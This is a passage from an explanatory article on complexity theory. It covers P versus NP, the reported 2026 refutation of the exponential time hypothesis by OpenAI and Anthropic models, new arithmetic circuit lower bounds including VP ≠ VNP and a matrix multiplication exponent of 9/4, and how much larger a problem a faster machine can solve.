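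The method's advantage is less clear on problems with less algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues also tried it on the problem of satisfying as many equations as possible in a large set, where each equation involves only a few bits. In one such case it beat the general-purpose ordinary methods they tested, but an ordinary algorithm they tailored to the problem did better. The method also requires each constraint to restrict a weighted sum of the unknowns, which the clauses of a 3-SAT formula don't do.

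## NP-complete problems and the refuted exponential time hypothesis

Nobody has proved that solving a 3-SAT formula takes much longer than reading it. Researchers' beliefs about the difficulty of NP-complete problems rest on conjectures. The best known is that P and NP differ. A much stronger one, the exponential time hypothesis, was the basis for hundreds of results until AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026.

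### P versus NP

Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, one polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP. Proving that P does not equal NP means ruling out every such algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. The question was still open in November 2026, when Brunner, Demaine and colleagues assumed P ≠ NP in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026).

Most researchers expect P and NP to differ. In a poll that the computer scientist William Gasarch published in 2019, 88% of respondents did. The evidence includes a long record of failed attempts to find fast algorithms, as well as a pattern in approximate solutions. If every clause of a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so satisfying seven eighths of the clauses is easy. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when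 some assignment satisfies every clause. Theorists have found similar thresholds for many other problems, with fast algorithms on one side and proofs of NP-hardness on the other. A fast algorithm that got past any of these thresholds would prove that P equals NP, but no one has found one. If the two classes were equal, it would be odd for so many algorithms to stop exactly at these thresholds.

Claimed proofs that P and NP differ appear regularly. One was posted on a leading journal's website in July 2021 because of an administrative error, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021). Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied to an article in another journal that claimed to prove an exponential lower bound for satisfiability. They objected that the article makes an unjustified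 assumption about how every algorithm for the problem must work.

Three theorems explain why the usual techniques can't settle the question:

- **Relativisation.** Some arguments, including diagonalisation, remain valid when every machine can consult the same oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay's two oracles give opposite answers to P versus NP, so no argument of this kind can settle it.
- **Natural proofs.** Many lower bounds for restricted circuits rely on a property that most functions have, that functions with small circuits lack, and that a computer can test efficiently from a function's table of values. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that a property of this kind for general circuits would also distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. If cryptographers are right that secure pseudorandom functions exist, this approach can't prove that NP-complete problems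 need large circuits.
- **Algebrisation.** The proof that IP equals PSPACE avoids the relativisation barrier by turning formulas into polynomials and evaluating them at numbers other than 0 and 1. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this isn't enough for P versus NP, because there are oracles that give opposite answers even when machines can also consult a polynomial version of the oracle.

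### The exponential time hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, there could be an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^√n steps, which is only about 3 billion for 1,000 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which rules this out. Under ETH, there is some constant ε > 0 for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

Before October 2026, the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n). It was published in 2019 and refines a method by Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane. The method goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses forces a variable's value, it uses that value, and otherwise it guesses at random. Each forced value saves a guess, so a run finds a satisfying assignment much more often than pure guessing would. For 100 variables, 1.307ⁿ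 is about 4 × 10¹¹, compared with 10³⁰ for exhaustive search. But Schöning's algorithm already took only about 1.334ⁿ steps in 1999, so 20 years of work reduced the base by less than 0.03.

ETH was useful because reductions extended it from 3-SAT to other problems. The reduction from 3-SAT to the independent set problem turns a formula with m clauses into a network with 3m points. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane showed how to replace any 3-SAT formula on n variables with a manageable number of formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. The number of points in each resulting network is then also proportional to n, so a subexponential algorithm for independent sets would give one for 3-SAT, contradicting ETH.

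Limits for problems on flat maps are weaker. To turn a formula into a flat map, a reduction must handle every crossing between links, so s variables and clauses can become about s² points. For finding a round trip through all n points of a flat map, ETH therefore excluded only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. Algorithms with an exponent proportional to √n exist, so ETH appeared to explain exactly how hard the problem is.

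In k-SAT, each clause can have up to k parts. The strong exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that no fixed saving over exhaustive search works for every k, so for any ε above zero, there is some k for which k-SAT takes more than 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Researchers used this conjecture and related ones to explain why some problems in P have no faster algorithms. One is edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. The standard method takes about N² steps for strings of length N. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed in 2015 that an algorithm taking N^1.99 steps would give an unexpectedly fast algorithm for satisfiability.

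### The theorem that refuted it

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released the paper *The Exponential Time Hypothesis Is False*, and Anthropic released its own proof a few hours later. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, the companies' AI models both found their proofs on 16 October.

OpenAI's theorem covers k-SAT for every fixed k. It gives an algorithm that counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula, which also reveals whether there are any. The algorithm makes no random choices and uses only a polynomial amount of memory. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, restate its running time for n variables and m clauses as

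(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

and, when m is at most a fixed multiple of n, as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n / √log n).

The logarithms are natural, and O(...) means "at most some constant times". The constants depend on k and, in the second bound, on the number of clauses per variable. As n grows, √log n outgrows any constant multiple of log log n, so both exponents fall below εn for every ε above zero, which contradicts ETH. The gain grows slowly, though, since √log n only reaches 10 when n is about 10⁴³.

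According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper, but the weaker bound is still subexponential and therefore refutes the exponential time hypothesis.

### Counting solutions by changing the formula

The main part of OpenAI's paper describes an algorithm with a slightly worse exponent, proportional to n(log log n)²/√log n. The algorithm first expresses the number of solutions as a sum. For a given assignment, each clause scores 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of these scores is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products over all assignments gives the number of solutions.

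If the variables fell into two groups with no clause connecting them, the algorithm could count the solutions of each group separately and multiply the counts. For 100 variables in two equal groups, it would try 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm alters them until they nearly do, then works out the answer for the original formula.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z), though they use different letters. Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses: the four where y is true, and the one where y is false and x and z are true. They then replace y in the second clause with (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number the algorithm can choose. To allow for values between 0 and 1, the score of "a or b" becomes the polynomial 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

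When T is 0, the formula is unchanged. When T is 1, the second clause becomes "z or z", so the two clauses have no variable in common. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The sum equals 5 − 2T for every T, though it doesn't count anything at values other than 0 and 1. An algorithm given the value at T = 1, which is 3, and the slope, which is −2, can compute the value at T = 0, which is the correct count of 5.

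For larger formulas the procedure is as follows:

1. Rewrite the formula so that each variable appears in at most three clauses. This can involve splitting it into many formulas and replacing a variable with several copies that extra clauses force to agree.
2. Replace the variables in the clauses with mixtures that depend on T, so that at certain values of T the formula almost splits into groups. Any remaining influence of one group on another must pass through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true.
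3. At each of these values of T, go through every combination of summary values. Each combination makes the groups independent, so count each one by exhaustive search and multiply.
4. Work out how fast the sum changes with T at the same values, how fast that rate changes, and so on. This extra information reduces the number of values of T needed.
5. Use the results to reconstruct the polynomial, and evaluate it at T = 0.

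Making the groups smaller speeds up the exhaustive searches but requires more summaries. Using fewer summaries or fewer values of T requires more rates of change, which take a lot of computation because they involve several groups at once. The proof is difficult mostly because it must limit all three kinds of work together. OpenAI's solution uses roughly √log n/(log log n)² groups, so each group contains a smaller share of the variables as n grows.

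An appendix to the paper proves the better bounds with a tensor network, a set of tables of numbers linked by shared variables. Anthropic's proof also uses tensor networks, but differently. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the central problem. There are K tables, and each pair shares a string of bits. Every setting of the strings picks out one number from each table, and the task is to add up the products of those numbers over all settings. With S bits in total, the obvious method takes about 2^S steps.

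Two tables that share a string must agree on it. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites these conditions as a sum of simpler terms, some of them subtracted, and each term can be calculated in an order that takes fewer steps. It then merges groups of tables and applies the same method to the merged tables. Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables, K, and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant, which is 1/√2 for the building blocks Majdoddin uses. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which gives the √log in Anthropic's bound.

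Anthropic's bounds on the running time are 2^O(km/√log m) for m clauses and 2^O(k²n log log n/√log n) for n variables. They grow with n at the same rate as OpenAI's, and they also include the growth with k.

### Where the new method overtakes the old one

OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constants hidden in its bounds. If the second bound's constant is C, that bound falls below 1.307ⁿ when C/√log n is less than 0.386, which means log n must exceed 6.7C². Grover's method would reduce the older algorithm's running time to about 2^(0.193n), raising that threshold to 26.8C². The table shows how many variables a formula would need to reach these thresholds, ignoring polynomial factors.

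| C | To beat exhaustive search, 2ⁿ | To beat 1.307ⁿ | To beat 1.307ⁿ with Grover's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | About 800 | About 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | About 8,100 | About 10²⁶ | About 10¹⁰⁵ |
| 10 | About 10⁴³ | About 10²⁹¹ | About 10¹¹⁶⁴ |
| 600,000 | A number with 160 billion digits | A number with 1 trillion digits | A number with 4 trillion digits |

The last row is the realistic one. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that C is about 600,000 for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, near the point where such formulas stop having solutions. The bound for formulas with any number of clauses is worse. Even if its constant were 1, it would fall below 1.307ⁿ only at about 10⁷⁹ variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer therefore beats Grover's method on 3-SAT in theory, but only on formulas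 too large to write down.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the new algorithm, which counts solutions, while the older algorithm only looks for one and relies on random choices. This difference doesn't matter in practice at these sizes.

Anthropic's algorithm has similar crossover points. Majdoddin calculates that the algorithm overtakes the best earlier method for counting solutions at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses when there are as many clauses as variables, and reduces this to about 2⁴²⁰ with a series of improvements. For deciding 3-SAT in general, the estimate falls from 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹).

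Further tuning won't make this design practical. Majdoddin considers a class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, that merge tables arranged in a grid. From a proved lower bound on the computation they require, he estimates that none of them can outperform other methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Dias and Lima study the simpler form of OpenAI's algorithm, which multiplies clause scores directly. Under their model of the computation involved, it takes at least 2^(c√n) steps on most random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. That bound doesn't apply to OpenAI's tensor method, and neither result rules out a practical algorithm based on some other idea.

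### Which limits fall and which survive

The new algorithms refute the strong hypothesis as well as ETH, because they are subexponential for every fixed k. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover, independent set and k-set cover among the other problems that now have subexponential algorithms. It reports no known subexponential algorithm for several problems whose solutions must be connected. The obvious way to express connectedness in a formula requires about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving of √log n.

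A similar obstacle seemed to block a more general result about nondeterministic machines. Such a machine can guess a bit at every step, and it answers yes if some sequence of guesses leads to yes. The obvious way to simulate t steps is to try all 2ᵗ sequences. Translating the machine into a 3-SAT formula in the standard way takes about t log t variables, which again cancels the saving. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* avoids this by cutting the run into short segments. For each possible pattern of movement between blocks of the machine's tapes, it builds a separate set of constraints with only about t variables. Solving all the sets takes 2^O(t/√log t) steps.

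This answers yes to the computer scientist Richard Lipton's question of whether an ordinary machine can simulate t guessing steps in 2^(εt) steps for every ε above zero. The answer is no relative to some oracles, even a random one, so the proof can't relativise. It therefore avoids one of the three barriers to settling P versus NP. But it does so by giving an algorithm, while a proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out fast algorithms for NP-complete problems.

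Results that assumed ETH are still correct as implications, but ETH is false, so they no longer support the limits they were meant to establish. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these limits survive in a slightly weaker form under the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH is that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict SH because, for any such ε, n/√log n is greater than n^(1−ε) when n is large enough.

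Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the corresponding statement about 3-SAT with n variables, so reductions can extend it to other problems much as they did ETH. For example, if a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of size s², SH rules out algorithms for the new problem whose exponent is below n^(1/2) by any fixed power. In the table, ε can be any positive constant, and o(n) means growing more slowly than n.

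| Problem | Running time that ETH excluded | Running time that SH excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent set in a network of n points | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Round trip through every point of a flat map with n points | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in three-dimensional space | 2^o(n^(2/3)) | 2^(n^(2/3−ε)) |
| One point from each row of a k by k grid, with all chosen points linked | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

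The lower bound weakens most for the grid problem in the last row. There are k^k ways to pick one point from each row of the grid, which is 2^(k log k), and ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better than trying them all. Bounds based on SH aren't precise enough to preserve a factor of log k in the exponent, so SH doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^O(k) steps. Szeider has proposed keeping the old limit for this problem as a separate conjecture.

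Max-3-SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Researchers had also used the related conjecture that it takes exponential time even when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Majdoddin points out that Anthropic's method can count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, in 2^O(m/√log m) steps, which refutes this conjecture.

The theorem doesn't cover formulas whose clauses can have any length. A standard conversion breaks long clauses into short ones by adding variables, which turns a formula of total length L into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to L. The new algorithms then take 2^O(L/√log L) steps. This is subexponential in L, but L can be much larger than the number of original variables, and then exhaustive search over those variables is faster.

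According to Brunner and colleagues, it is still open whether any algorithm can solve satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Backurs and Indyk's argument about edit distance uses this version of the problem, so their limit still rests on a plausible conjecture even though the original strong hypothesis is false.

Refuting ETH also leaves P versus NP open. ETH implied that P and NP differ, but they could still differ even though ETH is false. To prove that P equals NP, an algorithm's exponent would have to shrink to a multiple of log n, and n/√log n is far larger.

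### Conjectures as limits on future intelligence

OpenAI asked Impagliazzo and Paturi to organise an examination of its proof together with Ryan Williams of MIT. According to Enter.co, the three wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification and asked the company for all its raw data, which it agreed to publish.

Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years. In *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2020), Vyas and Williams showed that an even stronger conjecture, about how little time algorithms can save as k grows, fails for random formulas. In an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said that the news felt like a vindication. Paturi was surprised, but expected the research built around ETH to remain useful. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process".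 He expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences, but pointed out that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough.

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) affects about 50 of his papers. Anthropic put the number of papers that relied on ETH at more than 800. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen, who called the discovery "fantastic" but also described the steady flow of AI results as "psychologically taxing for many people".

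Those 800 papers made ETH look better supported than it was. Most of them assumed the conjecture and worked out what followed. They provided some indirect evidence, because a sufficiently fast algorithm for any of the problems they connected to 3-SAT would have refuted ETH, and nobody found one. But algorithm designers mostly look for savings they can use or at least measure, and no experiment could have detected a saving of √log n with a constant of 600,000. Decades of experience with 3-SAT were good evidence that it has no easily found algorithm that is fast on every formula of realistic size, and that is still true. They were much weaker evidence for ETH, which concerned only what happens as n tends to infinity.

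Claims about what a more capable reasoner could never do are risky when they rest on unproven hypotheses. In September 2026 someone could have cited ETH to argue that no intelligence, however advanced, would solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, and the argument would have failed within weeks. The hierarchy theorems and the lower bound on quantum search don't carry this risk, because they are proved for every algorithm in their models. P ≠ NP and SH are still unproven, and people believe them for reasons similar to those they had for believing ETH. They are safer than ETH was, though, because refuting them would take a much faster algorithm.

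If SH fails, Brunner and colleagues' next fallback is the conjecture that the exponent for satisfiability is at least some fixed power of the formula's length L, even if that power is well below 1. If that fails too, they suggest measuring the exponent in powers of log L instead. On that scale, P equals NP exactly when the exponent can be reduced to a constant times log L.

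## Limits on arithmetic proved in 2026

A month after AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, they proved several new limits outright. These concern the number of additions and multiplications a calculation needs, whatever the method. One settles a conjecture from 1979. Another determines how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices must grow with their size, a question open since 1969.

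### Arithmetic circuits

An arithmetic circuit computes a polynomial from variables and constants using gates, each of which adds or multiplies two earlier results. Its size is the number of gates. For example, a circuit with 11 gates can compute (x + y)¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025 terms when written out in full. The first gate adds x and y, and each of the other ten squares the previous result.

Lower bounds are as hard to prove for circuits as for algorithms, because they must cover every possible circuit, including those nobody has thought of. Circuits can reuse intermediate results and create unwanted terms that cancel later, so a polynomial with a huge number of terms may still take few operations to compute.

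For decades, the best lower bound on the number of operations needed to compute an explicit polynomial in N variables was of order N log N, which Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in the 1980s. In August 2026, Aaronson picked a new bound from an OpenAI model as the most exciting of ten results. Under this bound, computing the permanent of an n by n table takes at least on the order of n² log log n operations. The table has n² entries, so the bound grows faster than the number of entries only by a factor of log log n, which is below 3 even when n is a million.

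Stronger bounds existed only for circuits with a fixed number of layers. No such circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, according to *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026). Such circuits also can't multiply a long chain of matrices, which is easy for circuits with more layers, so the result didn't show that the permanent is hard in general.

### Determinants and permanents

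The determinant and the permanent differ only in their signs, as in the 2 by 2 formulas ad − bc and ad + bc. For a 3 by 3 table with rows a, b, c, then d, e, f, then g, h, i, they are:

determinant = aei + bfg + cdh − ceg − bdi − afh

permanent = aei + bfg + cdh + ceg + bdi + afh

The table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 10) has determinant −3 and permanent 463. A 13 by 13 table has more than six billion products to add up, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

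A computer can find the determinant of an n × n matrix in about n³ steps. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so the computer can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries. This method fails for the permanent, because subtracting rows can change it. For example, if a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), subtracting three times the top row from the bottom one turns the bottom row into (0, −2). The determinant stays −2, but the permanent changes from 10 to −2. The best exact methods known for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

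### Valiant's conjecture

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no shortcut for the permanent exists. He defined two classes of polynomial families, VP and VNP. A family is in VP if its number of variables, degree and circuit size all grow polynomially. *When Are Monomial Symmetric Polynomials Hard?* (2026) defines a family as being in VNP if each of its polynomials can be written by summing a VP polynomial over every way of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1.

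The permanent can be shown to be in VNP by giving each entry of the table an extra variable that is 1 if a product uses that entry and 0 if it doesn't. A small circuit can output the product of the chosen entries if there is exactly one in each row and column, and 0 otherwise. Adding up its outputs over all settings of the extra variables gives the permanent. These variables resemble the certificates in NP, except that VNP involves adding up the results instead of checking whether any certificate works.

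Valiant's conjecture is that VP ≠ VNP. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Over most fields, the permanent is VNP-complete, so the conjecture is equivalent to the permanent having no polynomial-size circuits. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, however, −1 equals 1, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A proof for every field must therefore use a different polynomial.

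The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is VNP-complete over every field, as *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes. The entry in row i and column j represents a link from point i to point j, and the polynomial adds up only the products whose links form a single round trip through all the points. For the 3 by 3 table above, it is bfg + cdh. If each entry is 1 where a link exists and 0 where it doesn't, the polynomial counts the round trips.

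On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, and about six hours later OpenAI released *VP and VNP are different*. The two proofs take different approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's theorem shows the number of operations needed to compute an m by m permanent grows faster than any fixed power of m. The theorem gives the same bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, and also covers circuits that only approximate these polynomials. Both companies published formal proofs in Lean. Anthropic's is about 73,000 lines long, and three independently written checkers have accepted it.

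The number of steps could grow faster than every power of m, as the theorem requires, and still grow more slowly than an exponential. An example is m^(log₂ m), which is about 10³⁰ for m = 1,000, while 2ᵐ is about 10³⁰¹. There may still be much faster methods for the permanent than the known ones, but none of them can be a polynomial-size circuit.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The textbook method for multiplying two n by n matrices computes each of the n² entries of the answer as a sum of n products, which takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the four entries are matrices, so a computer can apply it repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the number of operations by about seven, so the number of operations grows as n^2.81.

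The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries. By 2024 the best upper bound was about 2.371, and many researchers hoped that ω was 2.

OpenAI proved on 2 October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. The proof builds matrix products out of polynomial products. Multiplying p + qx by r + sx term by term takes four multiplications, but three are enough: pr, qs and (p + q)(r + s). Subtracting pr and qs from the third product gives the middle coefficient, ps + qr. In general, multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes only 2a − 1 multiplications instead of a².

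The proof also needs to separate calculations that share some of their data, so that they count as independent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) uses polynomial multiplication for this step. Applying it to an older construction by Strassen gives an exponent below 2.3212, and constructions based on polynomial products lower the exponent to 9/4.

OpenAI's argument didn't produce an explicit algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs one. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explains a version of the proof that holds over every field.

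On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω can't be lower than 9/4 over any field, so its value is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, the growth rates compare as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| Growth | Operations for n = 10,000 | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| n^2.25 | 1 billion | 1 second |
| n³ | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |

The paper also gives a bound for each matrix size. Any method of multiplying two n by n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). That is 500 million for n = 10,000. The bound is weak for small matrices. For 2 by 2 matrices, the bound is only 3, but 7 multiplications are necessary. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not this bound.

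*OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, by Kasanmascheff, reports that Aaronson was most surprised to see a proof of any exponent above 2. As recently as October, Majdoddin had described as out of reach a lower bound that grows faster than the number of variables for an explicit polynomial of degree 4. The new theorem gives such a bound for a polynomial of degree 3, the sum of the diagonal entries of ABC, where A, B and C are n × n matrices. The rates at which this sum changes with the entries of C are the entries of AB. Baur and Strassen showed that computing all of a polynomial's rates of change takes at most a constant factor more operations than computing the polynomial. Computing the sum therefore also takes at least on the order of n^2.25 operations, although it has only 3n² variables.

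### From matrices to lists with repeats

The lower bound comes from a seemingly unrelated problem, which is to decide whether a list contains any repeated entries. A network of simple components can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. The proof measures a network's size by counting its wires and the junctions where they meet, with at most three bits at each junction. As Kasanmascheff describes it, the argument goes like this:

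1. Suppose matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4.
2. The identities behind such a fast method would make it possible to compress many list-checking networks, each working on its own list, into one smaller network. The lists would share table lookups, and their wires would meet at fewer junctions.
3. Repeating the compression would make the network smaller and smaller.
4. Eventually it would be smaller than a separate lower bound for checking lists allows, so the supposed exponent is impossible.

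In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had posted a preprint claiming an exponent of 2. Sun's argument must contain an error, because its conclusion contradicts OpenAI's lower bound, which Lean has confirmed.

The bound for checking lists may matter more than the theorem it helped prove. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the bound also applies to Boolean circuits, which combine bits with "and", "or" and "not", as real chips do. A circuit that checks a list of size n for repeats needs at least n(log n)^a gates for some constant a greater than zero, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n, and Williams called the question "almost a black hole for research".

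OpenAI hadn't asked its model to work on Boolean circuits, and Zamir didn't know whether anyone at the company had noticed the result. The Lean proof doesn't cover the circuit result, but Zamir was sure it is correct because it takes little mathematics beyond what Lean has checked, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

### The Fourier transform

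The discrete Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the direct method takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, takes about N log N. Researchers made small improvements shortly before OpenAI's result. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) reached N(log N)^0.997, which saves less than 1% of the operations for a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

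The number of operations in OpenAI's November algorithm grows as N times a power of log N, and the exponent can be made arbitrarily close to ½. The company also proved that a linear circuit for the same task, in which each gate adds two values after multiplying them by fixed weights, needs at least a constant times N√log N operations. Whether a circuit can match this lower bound up to a constant factor is still open. Both bounds have been verified in the proof assistant Lean. For a million samples, log N is about 20 in base 2 and its square root is about 4.5, so the gain over the fast Fourier transform is modest even before constant factors are counted.

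The proof of the lower bound uses the paths from a circuit's inputs to its outputs. If the circuit were too small, its table of weights would split into two simple parts. The part from short paths would have few connections between inputs and outputs, and the part from long paths would be built from few independent combinations of the inputs. The weights of the Fourier transform don't split this way.

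### Random checks, estimates and quantum states

These theorems limit exact calculation in particular models, and a slightly different task can take far fewer operations. To check whether an n × n matrix C equals AB, a computer can choose a random column x of 0s and 1s and compare A(Bx) with Cx. Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced this test in the 1970s, and it takes about 3n² multiplications. It detects a wrong answer at least half the time, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss one is below one in a million. Without randomness, the number of operations needed to check a product of real matrices grows with the same exponent of n as the number needed to compute it, according to *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026).

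Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that the matrix theorem also bounds the border rank, the number of multiplications needed by approximate methods that can get arbitrarily close to the exact answer. But accepting a fixed error can make a problem easier. In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a randomised algorithm that, in polynomial time, estimates the permanent of any table without negative entries to within 1%, or any other chosen margin.

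Quantum computers also work outside these models. The quantum Fourier transform in Shor's algorithm acts on 2ⁿ amplitudes with about n² gates. This doesn't violate the bound for linear circuits, because the results remain in the amplitudes and a measurement can't read them out as a list. VP ≠ VNP also doesn't imply that permanents are hard for quantum computers, which can do more than add and multiply.

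### How close P versus NP is now

VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP, because an ordinary program can inspect the individual bits of its inputs, while an arithmetic circuit must treat them as unknown quantities. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if VP equalled VNP, NP-complete problems would have polynomial-size Boolean circuits, although for complex numbers the proof assumes a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone hoping to prove that NP-complete problems need larger circuits therefore had reason to expect Valiant's conjecture to be true, but its proof leaves open whether those problems do need larger circuits.

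The new bound for Boolean circuits is also far too small to prove P ≠ NP. Showing that some NP problem needs circuits larger than any polynomial would be enough to prove it, but the new bound, n(log n)^a, is smaller than n². Zamir said that if the chance of a solution had been 1% the day before, it might now be 5%.

Root.cz reports that after the November results, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Many of the results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, so their methods may apply to other problems. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford also thinks the results could bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but expects it to need new approaches.

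Earlier in 2026, the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* predicted that neither humans nor machines would settle P versus NP in its author's lifetime, partly because of the "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved by then and the Clay Millennium problems. That argument is weaker now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The post also argued that polynomial-time algorithms can work in strange ways, and a proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out all of them. The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis take more than polynomial time, but they show how unexpected a method can be.

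## How much larger a problem a faster machine can solve

A machine with a speed factor of s finishes any given calculation in 1/s of the time. How much larger an instance it can solve in the same time depends on how steeply the number of steps grows with the instance size n. A speed factor of a million multiplies the largest solvable n by 100 if the calculation takes n³ steps, but adds only about 20 to it if the calculation takes 2ⁿ steps.

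### Speed-factor arithmetic

Suppose a problem takes T(n) steps and n is the largest size that a machine can handle in the time available. A machine that is s times faster can perform s × T(n) steps in that time, so its largest size is the m for which T(m) = s × T(n). Solving this equation for four growth rates gives:

- For n^k, m^k = s × n^k, so m = s^(1/k) × n. Speed multiplies the size.
- For 2ⁿ, 2^m = s × 2ⁿ, so m = n + log₂ s. Speed adds the same amount however large n already is.
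- For 2^√n, √m = √n + log₂ s. Squaring both sides gives m = n + 2√n log₂ s + (log₂ s)², so the gain is larger for larger n.
- For 2^(2ⁿ), 2^m = 2ⁿ + log₂ s. Raising n by just 1 takes a speed factor of 2^(2ⁿ), which at n = 10 is about 10³⁰⁸.

The table starts from a budget of 2⁵⁰ steps, which take 13 days at a billion steps per second. The 1.307ⁿ row uses the best bound for 3-SAT before October 2026.

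| Cost | Original machine | s = 1,000 | s = 1 million | s = 10¹² | Quadratic quantum gain |
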